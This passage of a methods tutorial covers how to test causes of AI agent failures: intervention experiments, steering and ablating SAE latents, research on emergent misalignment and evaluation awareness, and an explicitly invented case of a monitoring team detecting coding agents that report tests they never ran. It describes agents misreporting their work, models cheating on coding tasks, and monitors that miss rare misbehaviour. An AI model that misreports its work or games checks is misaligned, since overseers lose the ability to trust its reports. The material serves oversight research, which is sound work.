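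Halfway through the runs, successful and failed attempts did not differ clearly in their overlap, and most of the gap appeared in the last quarter. Lee interprets this as gradual drift, in which one unusual call makes the next more likely, but we would expect the same timing if agents turned to unusual tools only after something had gone wrong. He acknowledges that some unobserved difference between runs could cause both the higher overlap and the success.

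The paper estimates that a monitor could raise the success rate of the lowest-overlap third of runs from 44.9% to 53.7% by restarting them three quarters of the way through. Nobody has run this experiment. The estimate assumes that restarted runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do, and that this would make them succeed. But 49% of runs across all 515 cases succeeded, so a fresh attempt with no attention to tools might produce about half of the estimated gain. A live monitor also has no way to detect when a run is three quarters finished.

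Lee proposes a much better test. Toolathlon's tasks run in isolated environments, so a researcher could copy a run at the point where it seems to drift, let one copy continue as before, and nudge the other toward the usual tools. Both copies would share any earlier mistake, such as a misread spreadsheet, so a difference in success over many such pairs would have to come from the nudge.

After an error, the agents called the same failed tool again about 47% of the time, whether or not the run eventually succeeded. So telling agents not to retry would probably not help much, at least on these tasks.

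### Dropping timed-out runs

Many agent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, stop an agent after a fixed time. If an analysis of the transcripts suggests a type called "ran out of time", it would be a similar mistake to remove those runs and see how well the agent does on the rest.

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It solves the task in 36, finishes with a wrong answer in 24 and reaches the time limit in 40. Its score is 36%, or 60% (36 out of 60) if the timed-out runs are excluded. But extra time would raise the score to 60% only if 24 of the 40 timed-out runs went on to succeed, the same success rate as among the runs that finished. That is unlikely, because agents tend to run out of time on hard tasks or when they are stuck. If only 5 of the 40 succeeded with more time, the effect of the limit would be 5 points instead of 24.

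Dropping runs that reach the limit can also distort a comparison between agents. Suppose a second agent solves the same 36 tasks but gives up quickly on everything else, so it never reaches the limit. Its score stays at 36%, while the first agent's rises to 60% only because that agent is slower to give up.

Giving the agent more time is an actual intervention, but it needs a comparison too. If the team reruns the 40 timed-out tasks with twice the time, some will succeed simply because the agent got a second try. Rerunning them with the old limit as well would show how many. The team could also save each run at the moment the limit stops it and let it continue from there. (If the agent knows its time limit, a longer one may change how it plans from the start, so the team would have to rerun all 100.)

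### An accurate critic that made agents worse

A team can run a real intervention and still test a different question from the one it has in mind. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that monitors an agent and predicts whether it will fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks, though some of this may come from recognizing hard tasks. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times per run.

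On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several sources, the best version of this system left GLM-4.7's success rate unchanged at about 70% and lowered Qwen-3-8B's from 57% to 55%. MiniMax-M2.1's rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the version of the system. The interruptions caused about seven of its successful runs to fail for every failing run they turned into a success.

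Vasudev and colleagues describe the trade-off with three numbers. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without the critic, $r$ the share of those that the critic rescues, and $d$ the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. Then

$$\Delta\text{success} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

The critic helps only if the failure rate $p$ is larger than $d/(r+d)$. In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks from the benchmark ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, with $r$ at about 12% and $d$ at about 56%. The critic should therefore help whenever more than 82% of runs fail, and the predicted gain here is 4.5 points. This prediction mostly restates the pilot data, because all three numbers come from the same pilot. The estimate of $d$ is rough, since there were few successful runs for the critic to ruin. On the full set of 202 tasks, success rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with the best version.

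The most useful comparison was with a system that interrupted as often as the critic did, but at random moments. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, random interruptions reduced success from 57% to 49%, while the critic reduced it to 51%. So most of the harm came from interrupting at all, and the critic's timing made little difference. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and abandoned it.

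The critic could have failed to help even if its predictions were right, and its failure is little evidence of why agents fail. Undoing an action doesn't remove whatever made the agent choose it, and the interruption can cause failures of its own. If a team warns agents classified as the retry type and their success rate falls, the warning itself may be the cause. To find out, the team could give the same warning at random moments to agents that aren't retrying.

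Vasudev and colleagues also estimated that a perfect critic, one that interrupted only runs that would otherwise fail, would have raised success on HotPotQA by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11 points without interrupting any runs, but this would require twice as many runs and a perfect judge to choose between the results.

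## Does an activation pattern that marks a behavior also drive it?

A team can also intervene inside the model. Suppose one SAE latent is much more active in runs where the agent repeats a failed command. The latent may help produce the retries, or it may only respond to the error messages that precede them. In the second case, the latent could still be used to flag likely retries, but changing it would not stop them.

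Researchers test this by editing activations while the model runs. *Steering* adds a multiple of the latent's direction $d$ to the activations $h$, and *ablation* removes the latent's own contribution, which is its activation $z$ times $d$:

$$h' = h + \alpha d \quad\text{(steering)}, \qquad h' = h - z\,d \quad\text{(ablation)}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of steering, and a negative value pushes activations away from the direction. If ablation makes retries rarer, the latent was contributing to them in those runs. If steering makes an agent retry when it otherwise wouldn't, increasing the latent is enough to produce the behavior. A latent can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

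### What ordinary prompts leave open

Researchers usually find latents by scoring how closely each one's activation tracks a behavior across ordinary prompts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that these scores generally can't determine the size, or even the sign, of the effect of editing a latent.

A small example shows why. Suppose a model's activation consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that happen to be equal on every prompt: (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on. The output is always the same number too. Many formulas fit these observations, including

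$$x_2, \qquad 5x_1 - 4x_2, \qquad -3x_1 + 4x_2$$

$x_1$ correlates perfectly with the output under all three formulas, but changing it alone has a different effect under each. If $x_1$ rises by 1 and $x_2$ stays fixed, the output stays the same under the first formula, rises by 5 under the second and falls by 3 under the third. More prompts of the same kind can't show which formula is right, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ always change together in them.

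More generally, ordinary prompts vary the activations only in some directions, and an edit may move them in another. Two models could then have identical activations and outputs on all of these prompts but respond to the edit in opposite ways. Any score that uses only those activations and outputs would be the same for both models.

How serious this problem is depends on how much the prompts vary. Guo and colleagues compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, and typically more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the directions that the prompts in a group covered. A high figure is unsurprising because each group had at most eleven prompts, so their activations could differ in at most ten directions, out of hundreds or thousands. More varied prompts would cover more directions. But if latents are scored one at a time, a latent's score could still include the effects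 of other latents that are active alongside it.

Anyone with access to the model can avoid this problem by computing the *gradient*, which gives a slope for each number in the activation. The slope is how fast the output would change if that number changed slightly. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass, a calculation developers also use in training. Multiplying the edit's change to each number by that number's slope and adding up the results predicts the edit's effect. If the model in the example really computes $x_2$, the slopes are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so the gradient correctly predicts that raising $x_1$ does nothing.

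### Removing the top-ranked latent

Guo and colleagues illustrate this with Google's Gemma-2-9B, which gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI, a scoring method that tries to account for latents that are active together, had selected 39 latents for questions about countries' languages. Removing the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353. Removing the 23rd was an edit a quarter as large, but it raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been lowering the probability of the right answer. The gradient predicted both changes closely.

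This example is unusually clear, so their tests across many prompts are better evidence. On the two other prompts they show, removing the 23rd latent raised the probability of the right answer by about 0.01. They also chose the example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required gradient-based selection to beat FDFI.

These tests covered four models and tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. Guo and colleagues removed the FDFI-selected latents one at a time and predicted the effect of each removal in two ways, from the gradient and from a linear probe (here, a regression of the output on the latent's score at the last token of the prompt). When a removal changed the output, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17 to 35%.

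The probe's result doesn't mean that probes usually predict the wrong direction, because Guo and colleagues also count a prediction of no change as a wrong sign. A probe that reads the last token makes that prediction for any latent that is active only earlier in the prompt. Steering at the last token avoids this problem. With edits there scaled to each latent's highest natural activation, the probe got the sign right for 65 to 83% of latents, and the gradient did for 95 to 98%. The probe was much worse at predicting the size of an effect. Its estimate for a typical latent was 22 to 36 times as large as the gradient's.

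Guo and colleagues also used several methods to choose sets of up to ten latents, then removed each set on held-out prompts. Removing the sets chosen by gradient had a larger effect on the answer than removing those chosen by correlation, a rank test or a probe, in all 28 combinations of model and task. This is a good reason not to pick latents for editing by simple correlation. The gradient sets also had a larger effect than FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the 95% interval for the average advantage included zero, so it is still unclear whether gradients are better than FDFI.

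The gradient is reliable only for fairly small edits. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a latent's highest activation, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half for 65 to 74% of the FDFI-selected latents. The method also needs a number to predict, which in this study was always the probability of a known answer. A description like "the agent gets stuck at some point" doesn't provide one. For the retry type, a team could use the probability, measured right after the error, that the agent's next command repeats the failed one.

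### Latents whose effects vary

A latent with a real effect may still affect the model differently in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) removed the same latents from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for possible next tokens changed. Few latents shifted the scores in a consistent direction. Latents for facts, such as which country a city is in, had somewhat more consistent effects. The effects of latents involved in copying or following a rule mostly varied with context, which makes sense because the word to copy is different each time. A retry latent could well behave the same way, since the command to repeat also differs from run to run.

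A latent can influence a behavior that it doesn't mark. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model built from known features. Of 22 features that each had a closely matching latent, 17 had a latent that was never active when the feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, this was true of only 2 of the 22. This can happen when a model stores two features as opposite directions. One latent then matches both features, apart from the sign, but it responds to only one because latents can't have negative activations. Subtracting the latent's direction still produces the other feature. A latent that is inactive during every retry might therefore still be able to cause retries.

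### The toxic persona

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong car repair advice, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for its cause in GPT-4o. They compared the model's activations before and after training to find a candidate type, then used steering to test it.

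1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen after fine-tuning and kept 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. The strength had to be low enough that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.
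4. They steered the misaligned models away from each of the ten, which reduced misalignment.
5. They read the texts that activated each latent most.

The latent with the strongest effect had ranked only tenth in step 2. It was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". Several of the others were related to sarcasm.

The change in the toxic persona latent separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the study. This is partly expected, because the ranking had used nine of the misaligned models. Two other results are more informative. The latent rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model's answers still showed no misalignment. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others.

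The steering results also suggest that emergent misalignment includes more than one type of behavior. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors. A latent for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. No single latent reproduced the mix of misbehavior seen in any of the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues point out that their case was fairly easy because they already knew about the misbehavior, a grader could detect it reliably, and the fine-tuning had been brief. When they ranked latents using the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. But they would have needed some way to recognize which of the 100 mattered.

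### A replication with random latents

All ten latents came from a single SAE, and SAEs trained with different seeds can learn quite different latents. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with other SAEs. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out. For each model, they picked 25 to 39 of the latents whose activation had risen most, choosing those with descriptions that sounded relevant, such as ones about manipulation or mockery.

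About 20% of these latents produced misalignment when Vetter and colleagues steered with them. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a latent for harmful jailbreak personas made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random latents per model from the same group of 200 that had risen most. In the three smaller models, the highest misalignment rate for a random latent averaged 0.06 to 0.20%, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the selected ones. The selected latents had a slight advantage because they were tested at additional strengths if they looked promising, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. So merely disturbing the model is not enough to make it malicious.

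How much a latent rose during fine-tuning did not predict how well it worked for steering. But choosing latents by their descriptions gave far better results than choosing at random from the same group.

In the replication, the latents that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently remove it from the fine-tuned versions. A latent that can produce a behavior therefore may not be what caused it during fine-tuning.

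Removing a behavior by steering can be equally misleading about its cause. Steering one misaligned version of Gemma 2 toward a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty cut its misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25%. This latent had become less active during the harmful fine-tuning, so steering may have reversed part of the damage. But politeness and malice may also be hard to combine, in which case steering could have suppressed the malice whatever its cause. One could test this by restoring the latent to exactly its level before fine-tuning. If misalignment disappeared only with a much stronger push, steering would be overriding the cause rather than reversing it.

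### How an edit can mislead

A more basic problem is that strong edits may damage the model's general abilities. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a model's activations normally stay within a limited region and that the later layers become less reliable as steering pushes activations outside that region. Suppose a team steers away from the retry latent and the share of runs with retries falls from 30% to 10%. The agent may have stopped repeating failed commands, or it may have lost the ability to write valid commands.

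Limiting incoherence, as Wang and colleagues did, catches the worst damage, but a model can stay fluent while getting worse at its tasks. The team should also measure something the edit shouldn't affect, such as answers to arithmetic questions or success on tasks that never led to retries. If those get worse too, the drop in retries is only weak evidence that the latent drives retrying.

Another control is an edit of equal size in a random direction. This control is easy to pass because Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and in a space that large a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.017 with any given direction. A random edit therefore hardly changes any particular thing the model represents. Other latents from the same group, as in the replication by Vetter and colleagues, are a harder comparison. If a latent chosen in advance has a larger effect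 than all 50 random latents, the probability of that result by chance is 1 in 51, or about 2%. If the team picked the best of 30 candidates, it should compare that latent with the best of 30 random latents.

Even two edits of the same size can do different amounts of damage if they leave the activations with different lengths. Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the activation, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that these changes have different effects. At high steering strengths, lengthening the edited activations modestly made the text considerably more fluent but hardly changed the effect on the intended concept.

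Testing several strengths helps too, but a larger effect at a higher strength doesn't rule out damage, since damage also grows with strength. Reversing the sign is more informative. Pushing toward the retry latent should produce more retries, and pushing away from it should produce fewer. If retries fall in both directions, the agent is probably breaking down.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes two more precautions. Its steering direction is the average activation on cases with the behavior minus the average on cases without it. It calculates the direction from half of its 100 cases and steers only on the other half, so the direction can't be fitted to the test cases. It also repeats the test with a steering strength of zero. Any change in that run must come from the software, the suspected cause of the bad forecast for calculator hacking.

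A failed steering test isn't conclusive either, because a vector can point almost entirely in the right direction and still contain a part that counteracts the intended effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines steering vectors made from such differences, which often shift behavior the wrong way. It isolates the part of each vector that lies along "sharp" directions, where the model's response curves most steeply. This part made up 1 to 5% of a vector's squared length, but steering along it alone reversed the intended effect in 53 to 100% of cases.

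### Testing a reading that nobody can check

Sometimes the claim is about the model's internal state, and there is no behavior to compare it with. Anthropic faced this problem with *evaluation awareness*, which is when a model represents a conversation as a test, whether or not it says so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) looked for it with a natural-language autoencoder, a kind of tool that did not help in the CHIVE study. The autoencoder consists of two models trained together. One describes each activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, not true descriptions, and the descriptions sometimes contain invented details.

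For each transcript, the tool described the activations at 50 random tokens of Claude Opus 4.6's responses. The transcript counted as showing awareness if a grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. If the grader wrongly flagged just 1 in 1,000 descriptions, about 5% of transcripts with no such reference would still count as aware.

They couldn't check the readings against the truth, so they changed the inputs in ways that should make awareness more or less likely:

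- **Tests and real use.** Two of 50 real coding sessions (4%) showed awareness, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned being tested.
- **Steering.** Pushing Claude's activations toward or away from evaluation awareness moved the readings in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried.
- **Realistic rewrites.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The readings were lower or unchanged on all 11, though several of the differences could be noise.

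A useless measure would be unlikely to pass all three tests, so the readings do track something connected with being tested. They may not track what Claude had concluded. The activations for an exam question contain information about its format, and the describing model started as a copy of Claude, so it may recognize the exam even if Claude had not concluded that it was being tested. Rewriting the question removes this format information, so that test has the same problem. In the steering test, the added direction came from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, so the descriptions may only have reported what the researchers put in.

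Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the describing model could infer more than the activation contains. They think this is less likely than when Claude is asked a follow-up question, because the describing model receives only one activation at a time. They advise using the readings to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly Claude believes it is in a test. In one evaluation, in which Claude could blackmail an engineer, awareness of being tested appeared less often in the readings than in Claude's own words.

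A stricter test would vary the format separately from the evidence that the model is being tested. Researchers could take casually worded requests and add a detail that reveals they are tests, and could also use exam-style questions from students who really need help. If the readings followed the format in both cases, they would reflect exam-style wording rather than the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

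In a smaller experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited text descriptions of Claude's activations to test whether the information described affected its behavior. A user asked Claude for a random odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, while the descriptions of its activations did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned both versions back into activations, and steered Claude with the difference at a single token. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector, and all its answers were still numbers. This suggests that the activations at that token carried information about the reward that affected the answer. But the setup is fragile, and Claude did not show the original behavior when used through its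 public API.

The most convincing check used the training data rather than the activations. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it, so the researchers suspected that some training examples had a prompt translated into English but an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Retraining without them would show whether they caused the switching.

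## How would a monitoring team test one new candidate from start to finish?

This example and its results are invented. In September, a company's monitoring team has a language model summarize what the company's coding agent told the user about testing in each of 50,000 runs, then clusters the summaries into 200 groups. One group contains 60 runs, and the model that names the groups titles it "reports a check it never ran". In a typical case, the agent edits code and writes that all tests pass, but the record of its commands contains no test.

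Real agents do similar things. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a rebuilt plugin only against a stand-in for the real service, then told the user it should "start normally". *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with the record of their actions and found nine reports that the record contradicted. In four of these, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

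The invented candidate is therefore plausible, but its title may still describe the cluster badly. The team reads all 60 runs and finds that 41 match the title. In most of the others, the agent did run the tests, but through a tool that the summaries left out. Simple controls, such as predicting membership from length and programming language, don't explain the cluster.

### Setting data aside

Before clustering, the team randomly split its customers into two halves. It clusters September runs from one half and will test on October runs from the other. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) recommends splitting the data in any study that discovers categories in text and then uses them to estimate an effect. By default, half of the documents are used to discover the categories and the other half to estimate the effect. Analysts can revise the categories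 on the first half as often as they like, but they may use the second half only once.

The split doesn't have to be even. An earlier version of the paper, *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), used 10% of 113,424 consumer complaints for discovery. That would be a poor choice for rare behavior, because a tenth of the runs might contain only a few cases.

The earlier version also describes an experiment in which researchers asked 1,000 people what the government should do with a man who had entered the US illegally, and told some of them that he had a violent past. The researchers found and labeled topics in half of the answers, then saw from the other half that some labels were inaccurate. Changing the labels at that point would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they repeated the experiment with 1,000 new people. If its definition fails in October, the monitoring team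 likewise has to write a new one and wait for November's runs to test it.

If the type doesn't appear in October runs from new customers, either the change of customers or the change of month could be the reason, so the team also keeps October runs from the discovery customers. If the type appears in the discovery customers' October runs but not in the new customers' runs, it probably depends on how particular customers use the agent. If it appears in neither group, it may have stopped occurring after September.

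### An outcome the clustering could not see

The held-out outcome can't be users' complaints during the run, because the summaries may have included them. It also can't be part of the candidate's definition. For example, one part of *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) defines an over-claim as a message that claims completion when no hidden test passed, so failed hidden tests could not serve as the outcome there.

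The team chooses to measure *broken merges*. A run counts as a broken merge if, within seven days, the user adds the agent's change to the project and the project's own test server then reports a failure. All the customers in the example have such a server, and the measurement doesn't use a language model.

Skipping checks may cause few broken merges if the checks catch few of an agent's mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, neither running the project's tests nor passing the last test run was associated with fewer "silent misses".

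### Two hundred chances to be lucky

In September, 10% of all runs lead to a broken merge, so we would expect 6 in the cluster of 60, but there are 15. If the cluster were unrelated to broken merges, the chance of 15 or more would be about 0.0007.

But the team tested all 200 clusters. If none of them were related to broken merges, about 10 would still pass a 5% threshold ($200 \times 0.05$), and there would be a 13% chance that at least one had a p-value of 0.0007 or less.

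The usual remedy is to control the *false discovery rate*, the average share of false findings among those the team keeps. The Benjamini-Hochberg method sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05$$

The team keeps the last candidate that satisfies the rule and all those before it. Suppose the eighth-smallest p-value is 0.0018 and no later one satisfies the rule. The limit for the eighth is $8/200 \times 0.05 = 0.002$, so the team keeps eight candidates, including the one about unrun checks. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the candidates kept this way will be false on average. A stricter method, the Bonferroni correction, would have dropped the candidate about unrun checks, because it keeps only candidates with p-values below $0.05/200 = 0.00025$ to limit the chance of even one false finding to 5%.

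Testing more features produces more false findings. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives the example of an experiment that tests 10,000 text features, of which 100 really differ between two groups. Even if a 5% threshold catches all 100, it also flags about 495 features that don't differ, so 83% of the findings are false. Carlson avoids Benjamini-Hochberg because text features overlap in complicated ways, and instead limits the chance of five or more false findings to 5%. In a survey experiment about inflation with 758 respondents, this method produced 162 findings, while Bonferroni produced 97. A team that only wants to know what to read next can accept a few false findings to get a longer list.

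Carlson also has a language model describe each feature, then tests the description on held-out texts and counts it as good if it classifies more than 75% of them correctly. This threshold is too lenient for rare features. If a feature occurs in 10% of texts, a description that matches none of the texts still classifies 90% of them correctly.

The team takes only one candidate to the October test, the one where the model reports running checks it never ran. It chooses this candidate because a user who trusts a false report has little reason to check the code. The October result needs no correction for multiple comparisons because the team tests only one candidate there.

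### Freezing the definition and checking the grader

The team's definition reads: "The final report says that a named check ran or passed on the delivered code, and the command record shows no run of that check after the last edit." This covers an agent that tests its code, changes it and reports the old result, but not one that runs a test too narrow to support its claim, as in the plugin case.

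A written rule can still leave room for interpretation. The BOBA study counted how often an agent's last test run passed and its closing message claimed success, and got 61.3%. An independent implementation of the same rules gave 56.3%. The monitoring team therefore freezes the definition, the grader's prompt and model version, and the code that prepares the runs.

Two engineers then label 600 older runs without seeing the grader's answers or the outcomes. One hundred are real cases, found by a broad search for reports that mention a check, and 500 are ordinary runs picked at random. The grader flags 90 of the 100 real cases, so its *sensitivity* is 90%. It wrongly flags 5 of the 500 ordinary runs, so its *specificity*, the share of ordinary runs it does not flag, is 99%.

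If the team changes the definition after seeing these results, it needs new labels. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by government institutes and other evaluators, recommends blind labeling and reviewing runs that the grader did not flag. But in the guide's example, Dubois and colleagues refined a definition after reviewing the validation results, then tested the new version on the same validation set. This can show whether the change fixed the known mistakes, but not how well the grader will do on new runs.

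### How a good grader hides a large effect

About one in 1,000 runs contains the behavior. In 100,000 October runs, we would expect these numbers:

| | Real cases | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged runs, or about 8%, are real. Now suppose that 30% of real cases lead to a broken merge, compared with 10% of other runs. The rate among flagged runs is

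$$0.083 \times 30\% + 0.917 \times 10\% \approx 11.7\%$$

The rate among unflagged runs is 10.0%, so a true gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to a measured gap of about 1.7 points. With 1,089 flagged runs, the standard error is about 1 point, so a test at the 5% level would detect it only about 40% of the time. A team that trusted the grader's labels would probably conclude that the behavior is harmless.

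A detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of runs were attacks, 7.6% of its alerts were correct. This fell to 0.4% when 0.1% of runs were attacks.

A standard formula corrects the measured rate for the grader's mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write it as

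$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of flagged runs, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. Here it gives $(0.01089 + 0.99 - 1)/0.89 = 0.1\%$, which is right. But if the grader really flags 1.1% of ordinary runs instead of the assumed 1%, the formula gives 0.21%, and if it flags 0.9%, the estimate falls below zero. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that for rare content, false positives matter much more than missed cases. To pin down the false-positive rate to within a standard error of 0.1 points, the team would need human labels for almost 10,000 ordinary runs, and that error would still be as large as the rate it wants to measure.

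Reading all 1,089 flagged runs takes much less work, about 90 hours at five minutes each. The team can then compare the 90 confirmed cases with the other runs and recover the 20-point gap, with a standard error of about 5 points. Human labels also help in later statistical analysis. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) finds that tests based on uncorrected model labels gave false positives 30 to 38% of the time instead of 5%. One correction method restored the 5% level with only 100 human labels.

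Reading the flagged runs doesn't reveal the cases the grader missed, and these may differ from the ones it found. Suppose half of the false reports are obvious and lead to broken merges 20% of the time, while the other half are subtle and lead to them 40% of the time. A grader that catches only the obvious ones could be right about every run it flags and still show a gap of 10 points instead of 20. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) found this problem in job advertisements. The jobs a language model labeled as remote passed a precision check, but the model missed the better-paid remote jobs, which made the pay gap between remote and other jobs look nearly 40% too small. Farahat corrected the estimate by having a reader audit both groups without seeing the model's labels.

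Only 10 of the 98,911 unflagged runs are missed cases, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The team instead writes a script to list unflagged runs in which the report mentions a check but the record contains no familiar test command, then reads a sample of those runs.

### How many turns a rare behavior needs

One version of the behavior would be much more serious. The agent might report that a security scan passed, although it never ran the scan, and then put the code into use. Suppose this happens in 3 of every 100,000 turns. The number of turns $n$ needed to see it at least once with 95% probability follows from

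$$1-(1-0.00003)^n = 0.95, \qquad n \approx \frac{3}{0.00003} = 100{,}000$$

One case gives the team little to study. The team would need about 520,000 turns for a 95% chance of finding at least ten. These figures hold only if the grader catches every case. A grader with 99% specificity would also flag about 1,000 harmless turns in every 100,000, so the team would have to read about 5,000 flagged turns to find those ten cases.

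### The October result

The October runs turn out as expected, with 90 confirmed cases among the 1,089 flagged runs. A fresh clustering also puts 52 of the 90 in one group, far more than chance would. Of the 90 runs, 27 (30%) lead to a broken merge.

The team compares these runs with runs in which the agent also skipped the check but admitted it, rather than with all other runs, because untested code may break more often even when the agent reports honestly. It fits a model on the comparison runs to predict broken merges from task type, project size and run length. The model predicts 15 broken merges among the 90 runs with false reports, but there were 27. The false report therefore helps predict broken merges beyond what the skipped check and those three factors explain, perhaps because users who believe it don't test the code themselves.

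The 90 runs come from 30 customers with three runs each, and runs from the same customer tend to have similar results. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the 90 runs carry about as much information as $90/(1 + 2 \times 0.2) \approx 64$ independent ones. Even with that correction, 27 is nearly three standard deviations above 15. The comparison could still miss a difference between the tasks, such as vague instructions that lead to both false reports and bad code.

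### Testing a suspected cause

In many of the 90 runs, the test program was missing from the agent's environment. The team suspects that the agent gives a false report when it can't run the program. To test this, the team installs the program for a random half of new runs.

If the rate of false reports fell from 0.1% to 0.05%, the team would need about 47,000 runs in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If the team instead selected tasks on which the agent makes false reports in 10% of attempts, it would need about 430 runs in each half to detect a drop to 5%, though the result would apply only to tasks of that kind.

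The team has to use the frozen definition in both halves instead of clustering the new runs. Egami and colleagues show why with an example where people in an experiment write about different topics depending on whether they received the treatment. The researcher finds two topics under some random assignments and four under others, so the effects in different repetitions don't refer to the same categories.

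In the hypothetical experiment, false reports fall from 10% to 2% of runs. Missing test programs therefore cause most of the false reports on these tasks. The agent might still misreport a check it can't finish for another reason, such as a test that takes hours.

### When the model or its users change

Suppose the company replaces the agent's model on October 16. The team analyzes the month's runs before and after the change separately, because pooling them would mix two agents. It also labels a new sample to check the grader, which may make different mistakes on the new model's reports. If the grader wrongly flags 1.5% of the new model's ordinary runs instead of 1%, the share of flagged runs rises from 1.1% to 1.6%, even if the new model makes false reports as often as the old one.

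*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that assuming a judge has the same error rates for different models can give the wrong result. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.18 for one model's answers and 1.53 for another's (guessing gives 1). In one of the paper's comparisons, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates led to the conclusion, with high confidence, that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

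A change in users can look like a change in behavior too. Suppose false reports occur in 0.3% of runs on large projects and 0.05% of runs on small ones. If the share of large projects grows from 20% in September to 40% in October, the overall rate rises from 0.10% to 0.15%, although the agent behaves as before. Recalculating the October rate with September's mix of projects brings it back to 0.10%. This correction works only for differences the team has recorded. Giving both models the same conversation openings, as in deployment simulation, also holds unrecorded differences fixed.

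The team should also fix the end date in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks. If it checks an ordinary significance test at ten evenly spaced points and stops once the result is significant, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method for repeated checks that combines model and human labels. It needed 616 human labels to estimate the share of false news headlines to within an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the next-best method. Estimating the rate of a behavior that occurs in one of 1,000 runs would require a far narrower interval.

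### How much evidence each decision needs

The amount of evidence a team should require depends on what a mistake would cost.

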